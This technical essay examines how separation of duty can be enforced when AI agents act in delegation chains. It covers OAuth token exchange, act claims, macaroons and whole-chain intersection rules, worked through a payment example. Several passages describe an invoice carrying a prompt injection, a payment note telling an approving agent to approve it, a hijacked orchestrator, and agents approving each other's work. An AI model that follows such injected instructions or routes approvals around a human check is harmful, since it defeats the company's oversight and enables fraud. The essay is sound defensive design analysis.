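- **It quotes her**, written Agent | Alice. The agent sends a signed message that Alice wants to approve payment 17. The server knows that the agent sent the message, but the agent could be mistaken or lying about Alice.
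- **It acts for her**, written Agent for Alice. Alice has signed a certificate that delegates authority to the agent, and the agent sends the certificate along with its message. The server now has evidence from both of them.

In Lampson and colleagues' version, the agent must also accept the delegation, because a request from "Agent for Alice" comes partly from each of them. Abadi and colleagues define the third relation using the second:

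B for A = (B ∧ D) | A

The symbol ∧ means that two principals make the same statement. D is an imaginary delegation server that confirms B's quotations of A once A has delegated to B. Nobody has to build D, and Abadi and colleagues thought it might be better not to, since that leaves no server for an attacker to break into.

The certificate proves that Alice delegated authority to the agent, which makes her the source. Even with the certificate, the server has only the agent's statement that she was the instructor for payment 17.

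The server can use both names to decide what to allow. For instance, it could let "Agent for Alice" prepare payments but not approve them. Abadi and colleagues wanted a file server to be able to refuse a workstation known to be malicious, even if a legitimate user had logged on there. Lampson and colleagues' system could use more names. In their main example, the rule for reading a file names the user, the accounting program and the group of machines on which the program may run.

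For a longer chain, the calculus nests the names:

Sub-agent for (Agent for Alice)

The position of the brackets matters. In (Sub-agent for Agent) for Alice, the sub-agent need not have checked that the agent was Alice's delegate, or even that Alice exists. Abadi and colleagues showed that a request from Sub-agent for (Agent for Alice) also counts as one from (Sub-agent for Agent) for Alice, but not the other way round. A server that accepts only Sub-agent for (Agent for Alice) therefore has better evidence for each link in the chain.

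The calculus can also express a joint request, for cases in which a server trusts two principals together but neither alone. If the access list for releasing a payment contains Alice ∧ Carol, both must ask for the same payment. This enforces separation of duty between named people, but an entry cannot require two members of the same group without naming them. Each Treasurer speaks for the group of Treasurers, and X ∧ X is the same as X, so the entry Treasurer ∧ Treasurer is equivalent to Treasurer and Alice can satisfy it alone. To require two Treasurers, the company would have to list every permitted pair by name or leave the rule to its workflow system.

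### Exchanging one token for another

Many web services now use OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets a user give an application access to a service without sharing a password. An authorization server issues the application a token, a piece of data that the application presents with each request. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues extended the framework to chains of programs in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693). A program that has received a token can exchange it for a new one to use with the next service. The specification is a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's protocols.

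A program that wants a new token sends the authorization server one or two existing ones:

- The subject token is required, and identifies the party on whose behalf the program is asking.
- The actor token is optional, and identifies the party that will act.

If the agent sends only Alice's subject token, the result is impersonation, in which the new token names only Alice and the payment service cannot distinguish the agent from her. In delegation, the new token names both Alice and the agent. Delegation requires an actor token, but even when the agent sends one, the authorization server may still issue a token that names only Alice.

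Impersonation does not always weaken separation of duty. If Alice prepares a payment and her agent tries to approve it, both requests appear to come from Alice, so a simple check for different users will refuse the approval. But the same check will allow the approval if one agent prepares a payment for Alice and approves it for Carol.

The authorization server also has to decide whether the agent may act for Alice. Tokens consist of claims, which are named pieces of information, and Alice's token can include a may_act claim that identifies the agent as an authorised actor. The server can compare this claim with the actor token. The claim only identifies the agent, so it cannot set a separate time limit for the delegation or restrict it to certain services.

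Jones and colleagues require the server to validate each token it receives, but not to check that the subject token and the actor token come from the same task. If Alice's token has no may_act claim and the server has no stricter policy, a program could combine her token from one task with an actor token from another.

### A token for Alice, an agent and a sub-agent

Suppose Alice wants her agent to prepare a payment, and the agent uses a sub-agent to enter the details. The company's programs could proceed as follows:

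1. Alice signs in, and the agent receives a token with Alice as the subject and a may_act claim that names the agent.
2. The agent exchanges this token, together with its own actor token, for one that names Alice as the subject and the agent as the actor.
3. The agent passes the new token to the sub-agent, which exchanges it in the same way.

The sub-agent's token might then contain these claims:

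```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "exp": 1791331200,
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "prepare_payment",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three claims identify the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it and the time it expires. The first "sub" identifies Alice as the subject, and "scope" lists what the token permits. The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, the sub-agent. The "act" claim inside it identifies the agent, which acted earlier. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor in the innermost one.

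In Digital's design, Alice signed the delegation to her agent herself. Here the authorization server typically signs the whole token, and the payment service relies on that server to record the chain correctly.

### What a service may do with earlier actors

Section 4.1 of RFC 8693 makes it an absolute requirement that a service consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it applies its access control policy. Jones and colleagues write that earlier actors in this chain are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions". The payment service may therefore base its decision on Alice, the sub-agent and the scope, but not on the agent.

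This affects any check that tries to look at the whole chain. Suppose the finance department shares one agent. Alice asks it to prepare a payment, and it does so itself. Carol later asks it to approve the payment, and it passes this work to a sub-agent. The payment service receives two tokens:

| | Token for preparing | Token for approving |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Alice | Carol |
| Current actor | Agent | Sub-agent |
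| Earlier actor | None | Agent |

The two steps have different subjects and different current actors. Only the nested claim shows that the same agent handled both, and a service that follows RFC 8693 is not allowed to refuse the approval for that reason. The rule covers only access decisions, so an auditor could still discover the overlap afterwards.

The service can still compare Alice with Carol because the subject is a top-level claim. But if Alice has transferred her Treasurer role to Bob and Bob's agent prepares the payment, the token's subject is Bob. The payment service then has to learn from the company's delegation records that Bob's role came from Alice.

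Protecting users' privacy can also make separation of duty harder to enforce. Jones and colleagues recommend putting as little personal information in a token as possible, which may mean identifying the user only by a pseudonym. If Alice's pseudonym changes between preparing and approving, she can pass as two people, just as she could with two user identifiers.

Nested act claims record who took part, and may_act limits who may act for whom. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) notes that neither shows a service what a delegate has already done or which operations the delegate must not combine.

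Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing policy engines, the programs that evaluate access rules, reduce a delegation chain to a single member, typically the most recent caller. Tallam proposes that they evaluate the whole chain instead. In the payment example, an engine that keeps only the most recent caller would have only the sub-agent's identity, so it could not compare Alice with Carol.

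### Keeping the first name in a cloud system

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, has a simpler record called source identity. A program that uses AWS can assume a role, which gives it temporary credentials with the role's permissions. It can then use those credentials to assume another role, which is called role chaining. The program can end up several roles away from the person who started the work.

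A person or program assuming the first role can set a source identity, such as "alice", in the request. AWS copies this value into every later session in the chain, and nobody can change it. It appears in the activity logs, and administrators can write access rules that depend on it.

If Alice's agent and sub-agent each assume a role in such a chain, the sub-agent's session still has the source identity "alice". The session does not list the programs in between, so an investigator has to trace the role assumptions through the logs to find the agent. A nested OAuth token would list the agent, but a service could not use that information to make an access decision. With either record, a service can base its decision on the person at the start and the program at the end.

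The source identity is only as reliable as the rules for setting it. It is text in a request, so a program that may choose any value could enter "carol". Administrators have to restrict the values each caller may set. They also have to require a source identity, because a session can otherwise start without one.

### Proposals for agent chains

Researchers and engineers have proposed more complete records for AI agents. In 2025, South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation, which extends OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect with credentials for agents, so that a service can link an agent to the user who authorised it. This is a research proposal, not a standard. Zhou and Zhang (2026) survey this and similar work in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* and point out that such records support access decisions, but services still have to enforce the limits.

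Zhou and Zhang also describe two emerging industry standards: the authorization specification of the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to each other. Both standardise how the two ends of a connection identify themselves and what broad permissions they have. A more specific system, AIP, uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to a particular operation.

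Several engineers have written Internet-Drafts at the IETF that build on RFC 8693. An Internet-Draft is a working document that expires within six months, and the IETF asks people to cite it only as "work in progress". *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for the act claim, because OAuth systems use several kinds of token and have no consistent way to represent delegation in all of them. The first version expires on 1 November 2026. A March 2026 edition of the draft also defines a machine-readable claim that classifies actors. With suitable categories, a payment service could use this claim to check whether a person or an agent was acting.

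*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) argues that RFC 8693 allows nested `act` claims but does not give common rules for building, extending or checking a chain over several exchanges. The draft is dated 15 June 2026 and expires on 17 December.

In this draft, the authorization server gives each workflow a random identifier that stays the same at every exchange. A program joins the chain only when it acts towards another program or service, and not merely because it has received a token. Nobody may remove or reorder earlier actors in the accepted chain, although a particular token may not show them all. The organisation chooses between two kinds of evidence:

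- In a declared chain, the authorization server vouches for the order of the actors, and the other parties have to trust it.
- In a verified chain, each actor also signs a proof that it took part. The proof covers the workflow, the previous state of the chain and the next recipient, so an auditor can check later whether someone has altered the history.

The organisation also chooses whether a service may see the whole chain, a selection of it, or only the current actor. It cannot change either choice during a workflow.

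Prasad and colleagues' draft would remove the obstacle in section 4.1 for systems that adopt it. A token that follows the draft carries a special claim, which allows a service to rely on the actors shown in the token. With full disclosure, the payment service could detect that the finance department's agent helped both prepare and approve the payment, and refuse the approval. The original rule would still apply to tokens without the claim.

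The check would fail if the service received only the current actor's identity. Prasad and colleagues state that disclosing only this identity is not enough for decisions that depend on earlier actors, yet their example of where to do so is a bank that processes wire payments. There, the authorization server would have to compare the earlier actors, because it may keep a fuller record than it discloses.

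The draft also leaves much of the comparison to the company. Each token describes one path, and the draft does not define how to find other branches of the same work. If an agent gives the preparation to one sub-agent and the approval to another, the payment service has to keep the chain from the first token and compare it with the chain in the second. The draft does not cover business rules such as separation of duty, or whether a request's content is safe. A signed proof shows that an agent took part in a step, but not that it read the payment.

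Even the name at the start of a chain may not identify a person. The draft by Prasad and colleagues lets the authorization server replace the user's name with an alias that applies only within one workflow. When work moves to another organisation, the server there may assign a different alias, and the draft provides no cryptographic proof that the two aliases refer to the same person.

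## Whom the check compares in an agent chain

The company's rule requires one user to prepare a payment and a different user to approve it. Suppose the payment service has a complete and accurate record of everyone involved in both requests. Each request may now involve a person, an agent and a sub-agent, and the rule does not specify which of them the service should compare.

### Three ways to identify an agent

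The systems and guidance of 2025 and 2026 identify an agent by the identity of the person it works for, an identity of its own, or a combined identity that names both.

If Alice's agent uses her identity, as in OAuth impersonation, the service's records show only Alice. A rule requiring two different users then compares the people whose credentials the agents used. Credentials show whose authority a request relies on, but someone else may have made the request. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI agents serve shared workspaces authorization must follow the audience* notes that some agents are automations that one user builds and shares with others. Suppose Carol builds one that approves payments with her credentials and lets Alice use it. Alice can then prepare a payment herself and approve it through Carol's automation. The service accepts this because the payment was prepared with Alice's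 credentials and approved with Carol's.

If the agent has its own identity, the company registers it as a separate user and assigns it roles. AWS recommends this in its security guidance, which distinguishes identity separation (the agent's identity is distinct from any human's) from permission separation (the agent has only the permissions its tasks need and never inherits a person's). The separation-of-duty rule then compares agents with other agents or with people, so if Alice has two agents, they count as two different users.

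A combined identity names both the person and the agent. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a policy engine that allows only what both have permission to do, so an agent that may approve payments cannot approve them for a Clerk who lacks that permission. Tallam applies the same idea to longer chains, where the last agent can use only the unexpired permissions that every member of the chain has.

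A combined identity contains the names that a separation rule needs, but the company still has to choose which of them to compare. If the check compared whole combined identities, it would treat "Alice through agent X", "Alice through agent Y" and plain "Alice" as three different users. Alice could then satisfy the rule on her own by changing any part of the chain.

### Four payments

In each of these payments, Alice and Carol are Treasurers, and the company wants two Treasurers to take part:

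- Alice asks agent X to prepare the payment and agent Y to approve it. Both use her authority.
- Alice asks agent F, which the finance department shares, to prepare the payment. Carol asks F to approve it. F uses Alice's authority for preparing and Carol's for approving.
- Alice asks agent X to handle the whole payment. X prepares it and passes the approval to sub-agent Z.
- Alice prepares the payment herself and asks agent P to approve it. An administrator has made P a Treasurer, so P uses its own authority.

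The table shows what happens if the service compares the performers, the sources, or everyone in the two delegation chains.

| Payment | Performers | Sources | Delegation chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice uses X and Y | X and Y: accepts | Alice both times: refuses | Alice is in both: refuses |
| Alice and Carol share F | F both times: refuses | Alice and Carol: accepts | F is in both: refuses |
| X passes the approval to Z | X and Z: accepts | Alice both times: refuses | Alice and X are in both: refuses |
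| Alice asks P, a Treasurer | Alice and P: accepts | Alice and P: accepts | Only Alice, then only P: accepts |

Comparing performers works poorly because Alice can still complete a payment alone in three ways. The check was reasonable when every performer was a person, but Alice can start as many agents as she likes.

Comparing sources stops Alice from using X and Y, or X and Z. For Z, this works only if the service traces Z's authority back through X to Alice, just as it had to trace Dan's back through Bob when Bob passed Alice's role on to him.

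Whether the company should accept the payment that Alice and Carol make through F depends on why it separates the duties. If it wants to prevent fraud by a single Treasurer, the payment is acceptable as long as Carol asked for this particular approval. If it wants a second reader to catch mistakes, the payment is less safe. If F misreads the invoice while preparing the payment, it may do so again while approving the payment. The invoice might also contain a prompt injection (text that an agent mistakes for instructions), which F could follow both times.

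A record of earlier actions solves the problem only if it covers both steps. Muruaga describes a system that refuses prohibited combinations of actions, such as preparing and approving, within one session. It would stop X and Z if they work in the same session. But it keeps a separate history for each session, and Muruaga assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions. Alice can do so by giving X its task in one session and Y its task in another.

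### Comparing whole chains

Wang and colleagues' Type-2 constraint, which compares both performers and both sources, suggests a stricter rule for agents. If u performs one step with source uₒ, and u′ performs the other with source u′ₒ, the constraint for separation of duty is equivalent to

{u, uₒ} ∩ {u′, u′ₒ} = ∅

In other words, the two steps must have nobody in common. One can extend this to chains of any length. Let K(s) be the set of everyone in the chain behind step s, from the first holder of the authority to the performer. The rule for the payment becomes

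K(prepare) ∩ K(approve) = ∅

Wang and colleagues did not publish this extension or prove anything about it, but it keeps the protections of the simpler checks. If the two sets have nobody in common, the performers must be different, and so must the sources. The rule also prevents an agent from choosing its own reviewer, because X is in both sets when it passes the approval to Z.

The rule requires the complete chain of actors, but RFC 8693 excludes earlier actors from access decisions, so a service that follows that specification could not apply the rule.

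It can also stop a company from making any payments at all. Many systems use an orchestrating agent, which receives every request and hands the work to sub-agents. If agent O does this for the whole finance department, then

- K(prepare) = {Alice, O, preparing sub-agent}
- K(approve) = {Carol, O, approving sub-agent}

O is in both sets, so the service refuses the approval. Hiring more Treasurers or adding sub-agents would not help, because O would still be in every chain.

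The company could have Carol approve payments directly, without an agent. It could also run separate orchestrating agents for preparing and approving. If neither is practical, it can exempt a set T of trusted parties:

K(prepare) ∩ K(approve) ⊆ T

Putting O in T lets the company make payments again, but the rule no longer prevents O from controlling both steps. An attacker who takes over O could send the preparing sub-agent a false invoice and then tell the approving sub-agent that Carol has agreed to pay it.

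An exemption is safer if O can only pass messages on. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that has a similar restriction. One agent builds a program, and another receives it by its digest, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, and can run it but not change it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) ties each approval to the exact bytes that the system will execute and allows the approval to be used only once. If Carol's approval covered the exact payment in this way, O could delay the payment but not alter it. Carol would still need to see the payment itself, because a summary written by O could mislead her about what she is approving.

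### The party that gave the instruction

The payment that P approves passes all three checks, although Alice is the only person involved. Alice is the performer and source of the first step, and P is the performer and source of the second. Nobody delegated anything, so no delegation chain connects Alice and P.

Wang and colleagues' definition of security doesn't expose the problem either. It requires that no group can do more with delegation than without it. Alice and P are both Treasurers, so they could complete a payment together without delegation. The definition assumes that P makes its own decisions, but P may just do what Alice asks.

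AWS's advice to keep an agent's permissions separate from any person's makes this situation more likely. The separation stops an agent from acquiring all of Alice's permissions, but it also removes her name from the authority the agent uses. The service can tell that she was behind the approval only if it knows who instructed the agent as well as where the agent's authority came from.

People who are not Treasurers could also use P. Okta, which sells identity software, demonstrates this in *An AI agent is not a service app* with an employee who is not allowed to change anyone's pay. When the employee asks an agent with its own service credential to make a pay change, the change goes through. When Okta gives the agent an identity designed for agents, the system refuses the same request under the same policy.

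An intersection of permissions would prevent this kind of misuse. If Bob, a Clerk, asks P to approve a payment, the policy engine refuses because Bob may not approve payments. But Alice is a Treasurer, so she and P may both approve payments in general, and the intersection includes approval. The company objects only because she prepared this particular payment, and an intersection of permissions contains no information about who prepared it.

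The definition of K(s) therefore has to include instructors. For a step s:

1. K(s) contains the performer.
2. If someone in K(s) received the authority for s from another party, K(s) contains that party too.
3. If an agent in K(s) acted for s on another party's instruction, K(s) contains that party too.

Now K(prepare) is {Alice} and K(approve) is {P, Alice}, so the service refuses the payment. The results for the other three payments do not change.

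The third condition applies only to agents. If Alice prepares a payment and asks Carol to approve it, Carol can read it and refuse. If the check counted Alice as part of Carol's approval, it would block ordinary office work. People and agents differ here in degree, since Carol might approve everything without reading it and a well-designed agent might refuse a suspicious payment. But the company chose Carol as a Treasurer partly for her judgement, and it may have no comparable reason to rely on P's.

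Several recent proposals call for records that could include the instructor. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) requires a single record of a workflow's authorization history, from its start through every delegation and access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that systems attribute each action to the human who authorised it. But for P, that human might be the administrator who made it a Treasurer, so a payment service would still need a separate entry for Alice.

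The entry should not come from P itself. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) explains that a policy engine always gives the same answer to the same input, so an agent that supplies false information can reliably get a wrong answer. It proposes that other components confirm the facts a decision depends on. In the payment example, the system that delivers messages to P could record who sent them.

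Even an accurate log of messages may not identify everyone who instructed an agent. P has to read the payment that Alice prepared in order to approve it. If everything that influenced P counted as an instruction, Alice would be behind every approval of her payments. Zhou and Zhang point out that information can influence an agent's decisions without granting it any authority, and that a system has to know where the information came from to treat it correctly. But suppose Alice writes in the payment description that Carol has already agreed and that P should approve it immediately. If P follows the note, Alice has instructed it, even though she sent P no message and the log does not list her as an instructor.

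### A chain that starts with one person

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a way to add agents to an organisation's existing access rules without rewriting them. They require agents to have their own identities, and to act only when a user has delegated authority to them. Their framework covers six types of delegation:

- Full: the agent can do whatever the user can.
- Scoped: the agent receives only some of the user's actions or resources.
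- Conditional: the delegation is valid only in certain circumstances, such as when the agent runs inside the company's network.
- Depth-bounded: the agent can pass the authority on a limited number of times.
- Temporal: the delegation is valid only for a certain period.
- Group: the delegation is valid only if several people authorise it.

Ibrahim and Li's system stores people, agents and resources in a graph, with a link for each delegation. When an agent asks to use a resource, the system looks for a path of valid delegations from a person who may use that resource. It also checks that the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation.

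In the paper's main example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which delegates reading documents to one agent and changing code to another. If a document contains a malicious instruction to publish the code, the reading agent cannot carry it out, because it has no permission to change code. The planning agent would have to delegate that permission separately. This limits what each agent can do, but both delegation chains still start with Alice.

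Their main theorem describes what the system guarantees. If agent a has permission r for object o, there is a human u such that:

1. u has permission r for o under the organisation's original rules;
2. a chain of valid delegations leads from u to a;
3. a has an active session in a scope that covers o.

The theorem guarantees a suitable person behind each permission, but it does not require the people behind two steps to be different. When X prepares a payment and Y approves it, Alice is a suitable u for both steps, so the payment meets every condition with only one Treasurer behind it.

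The theorem also does not identify which person an agent is acting for. If Alice and Carol have both delegated to F, either of them could be u. In Ibrahim and Li's published schema, a session records the agent but not the user. A payment service that compared sources would have to get the user's name elsewhere, such as from the request that started the session.

Under this framework, P could not be a Treasurer in its own right, because every agent needs a human delegator. But someone other than the delegator can still instruct the agent. Suppose Carol delegates her authority to P for a month, and Alice prepares a payment and asks P to approve it. Carol satisfies the theorem's conditions for the approval, and the sources of the two steps are Alice and Carol. Only a record of Alice's request would show that she initiated both steps.

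Limiting the depth of delegation does not prevent Alice from using two agents. Ibrahim and Li write the limit as K, a number unrelated to the set K(s). With K = 0, an agent cannot delegate further, so X could not pass the approval to Z, but Alice could still delegate directly to both X and Y. With K = 1, an agent can delegate further once. For a small limit, the rules can define a separate relation for each level of the chain.

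Group delegation comes closer to separation of duty, since it can require n people out of a group of m to authorise a delegation. The company could require two Treasurers to agree before any agent receives the Treasurer role. However, if Alice and Carol authorise X once, X could prepare and approve payments for as long as the delegation lasts, without either person reviewing them. To preserve the original rule, the company would have to limit each delegation to a single payment. The rules that Ibrahim and Li use have no general way to count people, so a separate trusted component has to confirm that enough people have agreed before the system adds the delegation.

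Ibrahim and Li tested the framework on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,200 users. Adding the agents made permission checks take up to 2.2 times as long on average, but the median check still took less than 7 milliseconds. Tracing a chain to its human source is therefore fairly fast, at least on such data.

### Responsibility along the chain

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the word delegation more broadly, to include handing over a task and the responsibility for it, as well as authority. It calls for every system to keep a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. If Alice asks P to approve a payment, she delegates a task even though P already has the authority. This record would therefore include her, unlike a record of permissions alone.

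One agent in a chain can also check the work of others. Suppose agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C. A may be unable to monitor C directly, so B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A checks B's own work and whether B has properly checked C's. In this arrangement, each agent remains responsible for everything it accepted, including work it passed on.

This may be enough to settle who is liable for a mistake. It is weaker evidence for separation of duty, because B chooses C and then vouches for it. If X prepares a payment and chooses Z to approve it, a signed report from X does little more to protect the company. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify how B monitors others, which would improve the report but would not make B independent of C.

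Another of their proposals is more useful for the payment. It separates permission to do something from permission to let others do it, which they call a meta-permission. An agent that is good at a task but can't judge which other agents to trust with it might have to ask an outside verifier to approve the transfer of permissions. The company could give this verifier the separation rule. If X then tried to pass the approval to Z, the verifier would find that X had prepared the payment and refuse the transfer.

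Long chains also make it hard to hold anyone responsible, since a user cannot reasonably inspect every sub-agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks, points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the human to renew its authority. For the payment, the company would also have to specify which human the agent asks. X would have to stop before the approval and ask Carol, because Alice could tell it to continue.

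Tomašev and colleagues also worry that agents may carry out instructions too readily. An agent that refuses only clearly forbidden requests will pass on a subtly wrong one, and so will the agent after it. Agents may also be reluctant to challenge a request because they are trained to follow instructions and please the user. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a human to confirm them. A reviewer in a separation of duty needs this ability more than most agents, because its only purpose is to refuse payments that should not go ahead.

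Asking people more questions also has a drawback, because Carol may begin to approve requests without thinking if agents send her too many. Tomašev and colleagues recommend asking for more attention only when a task is important or uncertain. They also warn against including people in a chain just so that someone can take the blame. Carol's name in K(approve) shows that she took part, but not that she had a realistic chance to stop the payment.

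### When two agents count as two parties

The checks so far treat X and Y as different agents because they have different identifiers. But they may run on the same language model, and they may both belong to Alice. People disagree about whether a company should count them as separate parties.

One argument for counting agents that share a model as separate parties is that access control concerns permissions. Zhou and Zhang note that tasks which share a model can still have different identities and different grants of authority. *L3M* uses such differences to keep its builder and runner apart. A separate stage of the build fetches software packages, with access only to public information about what the program needs. Building and running take place without network access, and the builder cannot run what it has built. An attacker who controls one of the two agents therefore cannot do the work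 of the other, even if both use the same model.

Approving a payment is different, because the approving agent has the permissions to let a false payment through. The company relies on it to catch and refuse the payment. Limits on permissions cannot guarantee that, so it matters whether the approving agent is likely to make the same mistake as the preparing one.

A second agent may help. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends a maker and a separate checker when a language model judges the work. It explains that a model tends to stop producing new ideas once it trusts its own answer, and that disagreement between independent agents can counter this. Jing cites Microsoft guidance that recommends multi-agent designs where rules require separation, and gives the example of financial services, where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them.

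How much the second agent helps depends on whether the two tend to fail together. Suppose that each agent overlooks a false invoice with probability p, and that c is the correlation between their failures. The probability that both overlook it is

p² + c · p(1 − p)

If each agent overlooks 10% of false invoices and their failures are unrelated, 1% get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. If both agents always overlook the same invoices, 10% get through, and the second agent adds nothing. These figures are illustrative, but they show why two instances of one model may be a much weaker check than two independent reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues raise the same concern about economies of agents, where reliance on a few models could make many agents fail at once.

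Giving the instances different names does not make them more independent. Red Hat describes deploying the same agent software several times with different permissions, for example once for human resources and once for finance and engineering. A company could also deploy one program as both "payment-preparer" and "payment-approver", and a check of performers would count two parties. Tomašev and colleagues list a deliberate version of this, the Sybil attack, among the threats to agent markets. In this attack, one adversary creates many identities that appear unrelated.

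Adding an agent may not create a check. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures authority by looking for minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups that can bring about an outcome only if every member takes part. In its example, a bank compensates a client. If a Case Handler can make the payment alone, the smallest coalition has one member. If the bank also requires a Payment Reviewer, the smallest coalition has two. But if the bank instead adds a second Case Handler who can also pay alone, there are two coalitions of one, and neither handler needs the other's agreement. The paper calls this authority replication, as opposed to authority separation. Sub-agents that inherit all of their parent's permissions replicate its authority.

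Chen and colleagues' measure also treats each reviewer as a separate party, regardless of how independent or careful it is. If a system requires both X and Y for each payment, the smallest coalition has two members, even if both agents belong to Alice and do whatever she asks. They acknowledge this limitation.

Two agents with the same owner are a poor defence against fraud, because the owner can instruct both. Jing quotes an industry analysis noting that people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can "by routing through each other". *The AAM/5C Model* likewise argues that separating powers is worthwhile only if the parties who hold them cannot work together to get around the rules. It relies on independent channels, and on two distinct human identities for changes to the rules that govern agents.

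A company can account for ownership by adding each agent's owner to K(s), even when the owner gave no instruction for the payment. Alice's two agents would then always have her in common. Adding the underlying model to K(s) would also protect against shared mistakes, but it would block every payment in a company whose agents all use one model. Such a company would need a second model, or a person who reads each payment before approving it.

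## Why narrower permissions do not keep duties apart

Many proposals for agent chains also limit each agent's authority through attenuation, which means that a delegator can pass on only permissions it holds. If Alice may prepare and approve payments, she can give her agent either permission or both, but she cannot let it change suppliers' bank details, because she may not do that herself. The same rule applies when the agent delegates to a sub-agent.

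Tomašev and colleagues go further, saying that an agent should pass on only the authority the sub-task requires, never its full authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds the idea of narrowing authority at every step in several proposals, but describes it as an intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a settled consensus.

The idea is much older than AI agents. Muruaga traces it to capabilities, which Dennis and Van Horn introduced in 1966. A capability is an unforgeable token that gives its holder access to a resource. PBDM0, a delegation model for people, already applied the same rule.

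### Nobody exceeds the first delegator

Let P₀ be the permissions of the first delegator and Pᵢ the permissions that the i-th party in the chain receives. Attenuation requires Pᵢ ⊆ Pᵢ₋₁ at every step. It follows that nobody in the chain can have a permission that the first delegator lacks:

1. P₁ ⊆ P₀, by the rule.
2. If Pᵢ₋₁ ⊆ P₀, then Pᵢ ⊆ Pᵢ₋₁ ⊆ P₀, so by induction the same holds for every party in the chain.

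*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves the same result for skills, packages of instructions and code that an agent can use and that may call other skills.

This is a useful guarantee. If Alice gives her agent only permission to prepare payments, the agent cannot use her authority to approve one, and neither can any sub-agent it brings in. But the system must determine whether one permission is narrower than another. Ibrahim and Li point out that this requires an ordering of scopes. Permission to approve payments below $1,000 is narrower than permission to approve any payment, but it is neither narrower nor wider than permission to approve payments to one supplier.

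### Tokens that their holders can narrow

*AIP* (2026) notes that only the authorization server can narrow an OAuth token's scope. An agent therefore has to contact the server each time it wants to delegate only part of its access. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token, the macaroon, that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. A macaroon contains a list of conditions, called caveats. Any holder can add a caveat, but nobody can remove one.

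Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the code, and the code does not reveal the key. Suppose the payment service has a secret key K:

1. The service chooses a random identifier n, computes s₀ = HMAC(K, n), and gives Alice n and s₀.
2. Alice adds the caveat c₁, "operation = prepare". She computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) and gives her agent n, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀.
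3. The agent adds the caveat c₂, "payment = 17". It computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) and gives the sub-agent n, c₁, c₂ and s₂.

When the sub-agent presents the macaroon, the service repeats the three calculations from K and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the request satisfies both caveats. The sub-agent cannot remove c₂ because it would need s₁, which it cannot work out from s₂.

The drawback is that only the payment service can check the macaroon, because nobody else has K. *Vouchsafe* (2026) also describes Biscuit, a kind of token that uses public-key signatures instead, so other parties can check it without sharing a secret.

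*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) adapts macaroons to chains of agents. A central server reads the user's request and issues a macaroon with the permissions that seem relevant. Each agent in the chain adds its identity and a list of the permissions it is passing on. Before a service carries out an action, the server checks that every list includes the necessary permission and that the user and all the agents are allowed to perform it. In the paper's measurements, adding a restriction took an agent about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 milliseconds for OAuth token exchange.

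### Two ways to join the duties

Suppose Alice gives her invoice agent permission to prepare payment 17 and her banking agent permission to approve it. Each agent has less authority than Alice, and neither can do the other's job, but together they complete the payment by using Alice's authority twice.

Narrower permissions would not help, because each agent already has the smallest permission it needs for its work. CAPMAS would not stop the payment either. When an agent delegates, it restricts a copy of its macaroon and keeps the original. In Veski and colleagues' example, a coordinating agent gives one agent access to project records, then uses its original macaroon to give another agent access to personnel records. It needs this ability to do its job, but could also use it to give one agent permission to prepare a payment and another permission to approve it. The server's published procedure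 checks one macaroon at a time, and each would pass.

Now suppose Alice lets F, the finance department's shared agent, prepare payment 17, and Carol lets F approve it. Each has delegated only some of her permissions, but F now has permission for both steps. This is accumulation, which matters if the company wants a second reader to catch mistakes.

If the company has separate Preparer and Approver roles, so that Alice can only prepare payments and Carol can only approve them, F even acquires a combination of permissions that neither of them has. This does not contradict the proof, which concerns a single chain, because F is at the end of two:

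P(F) = {prepare} ∪ {approve}

Birgisson and colleagues mention this possibility when they list the practical advantages of macaroons, noting that principals "may gain authority simply by gathering macaroons".

Attenuation fails in both cases because it limits each delegation path separately. Authority can shrink along two paths even if they start with the same person or end with the same agent. To enforce separation of duty, the company has to compare the path behind the preparation with the path behind the approval, as the whole-chain rule does.

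Some agent systems therefore treat narrower permissions and separation of duty as separate safeguards. In *L3M*, an agent can grant authority to its children but never to itself. The system also enforces a few separations of duty for every agent, while others are optional patterns that designers can build from grants and other components. Tallam adds rules that depend on what has already happened in a session, to prevent dangerous combinations.

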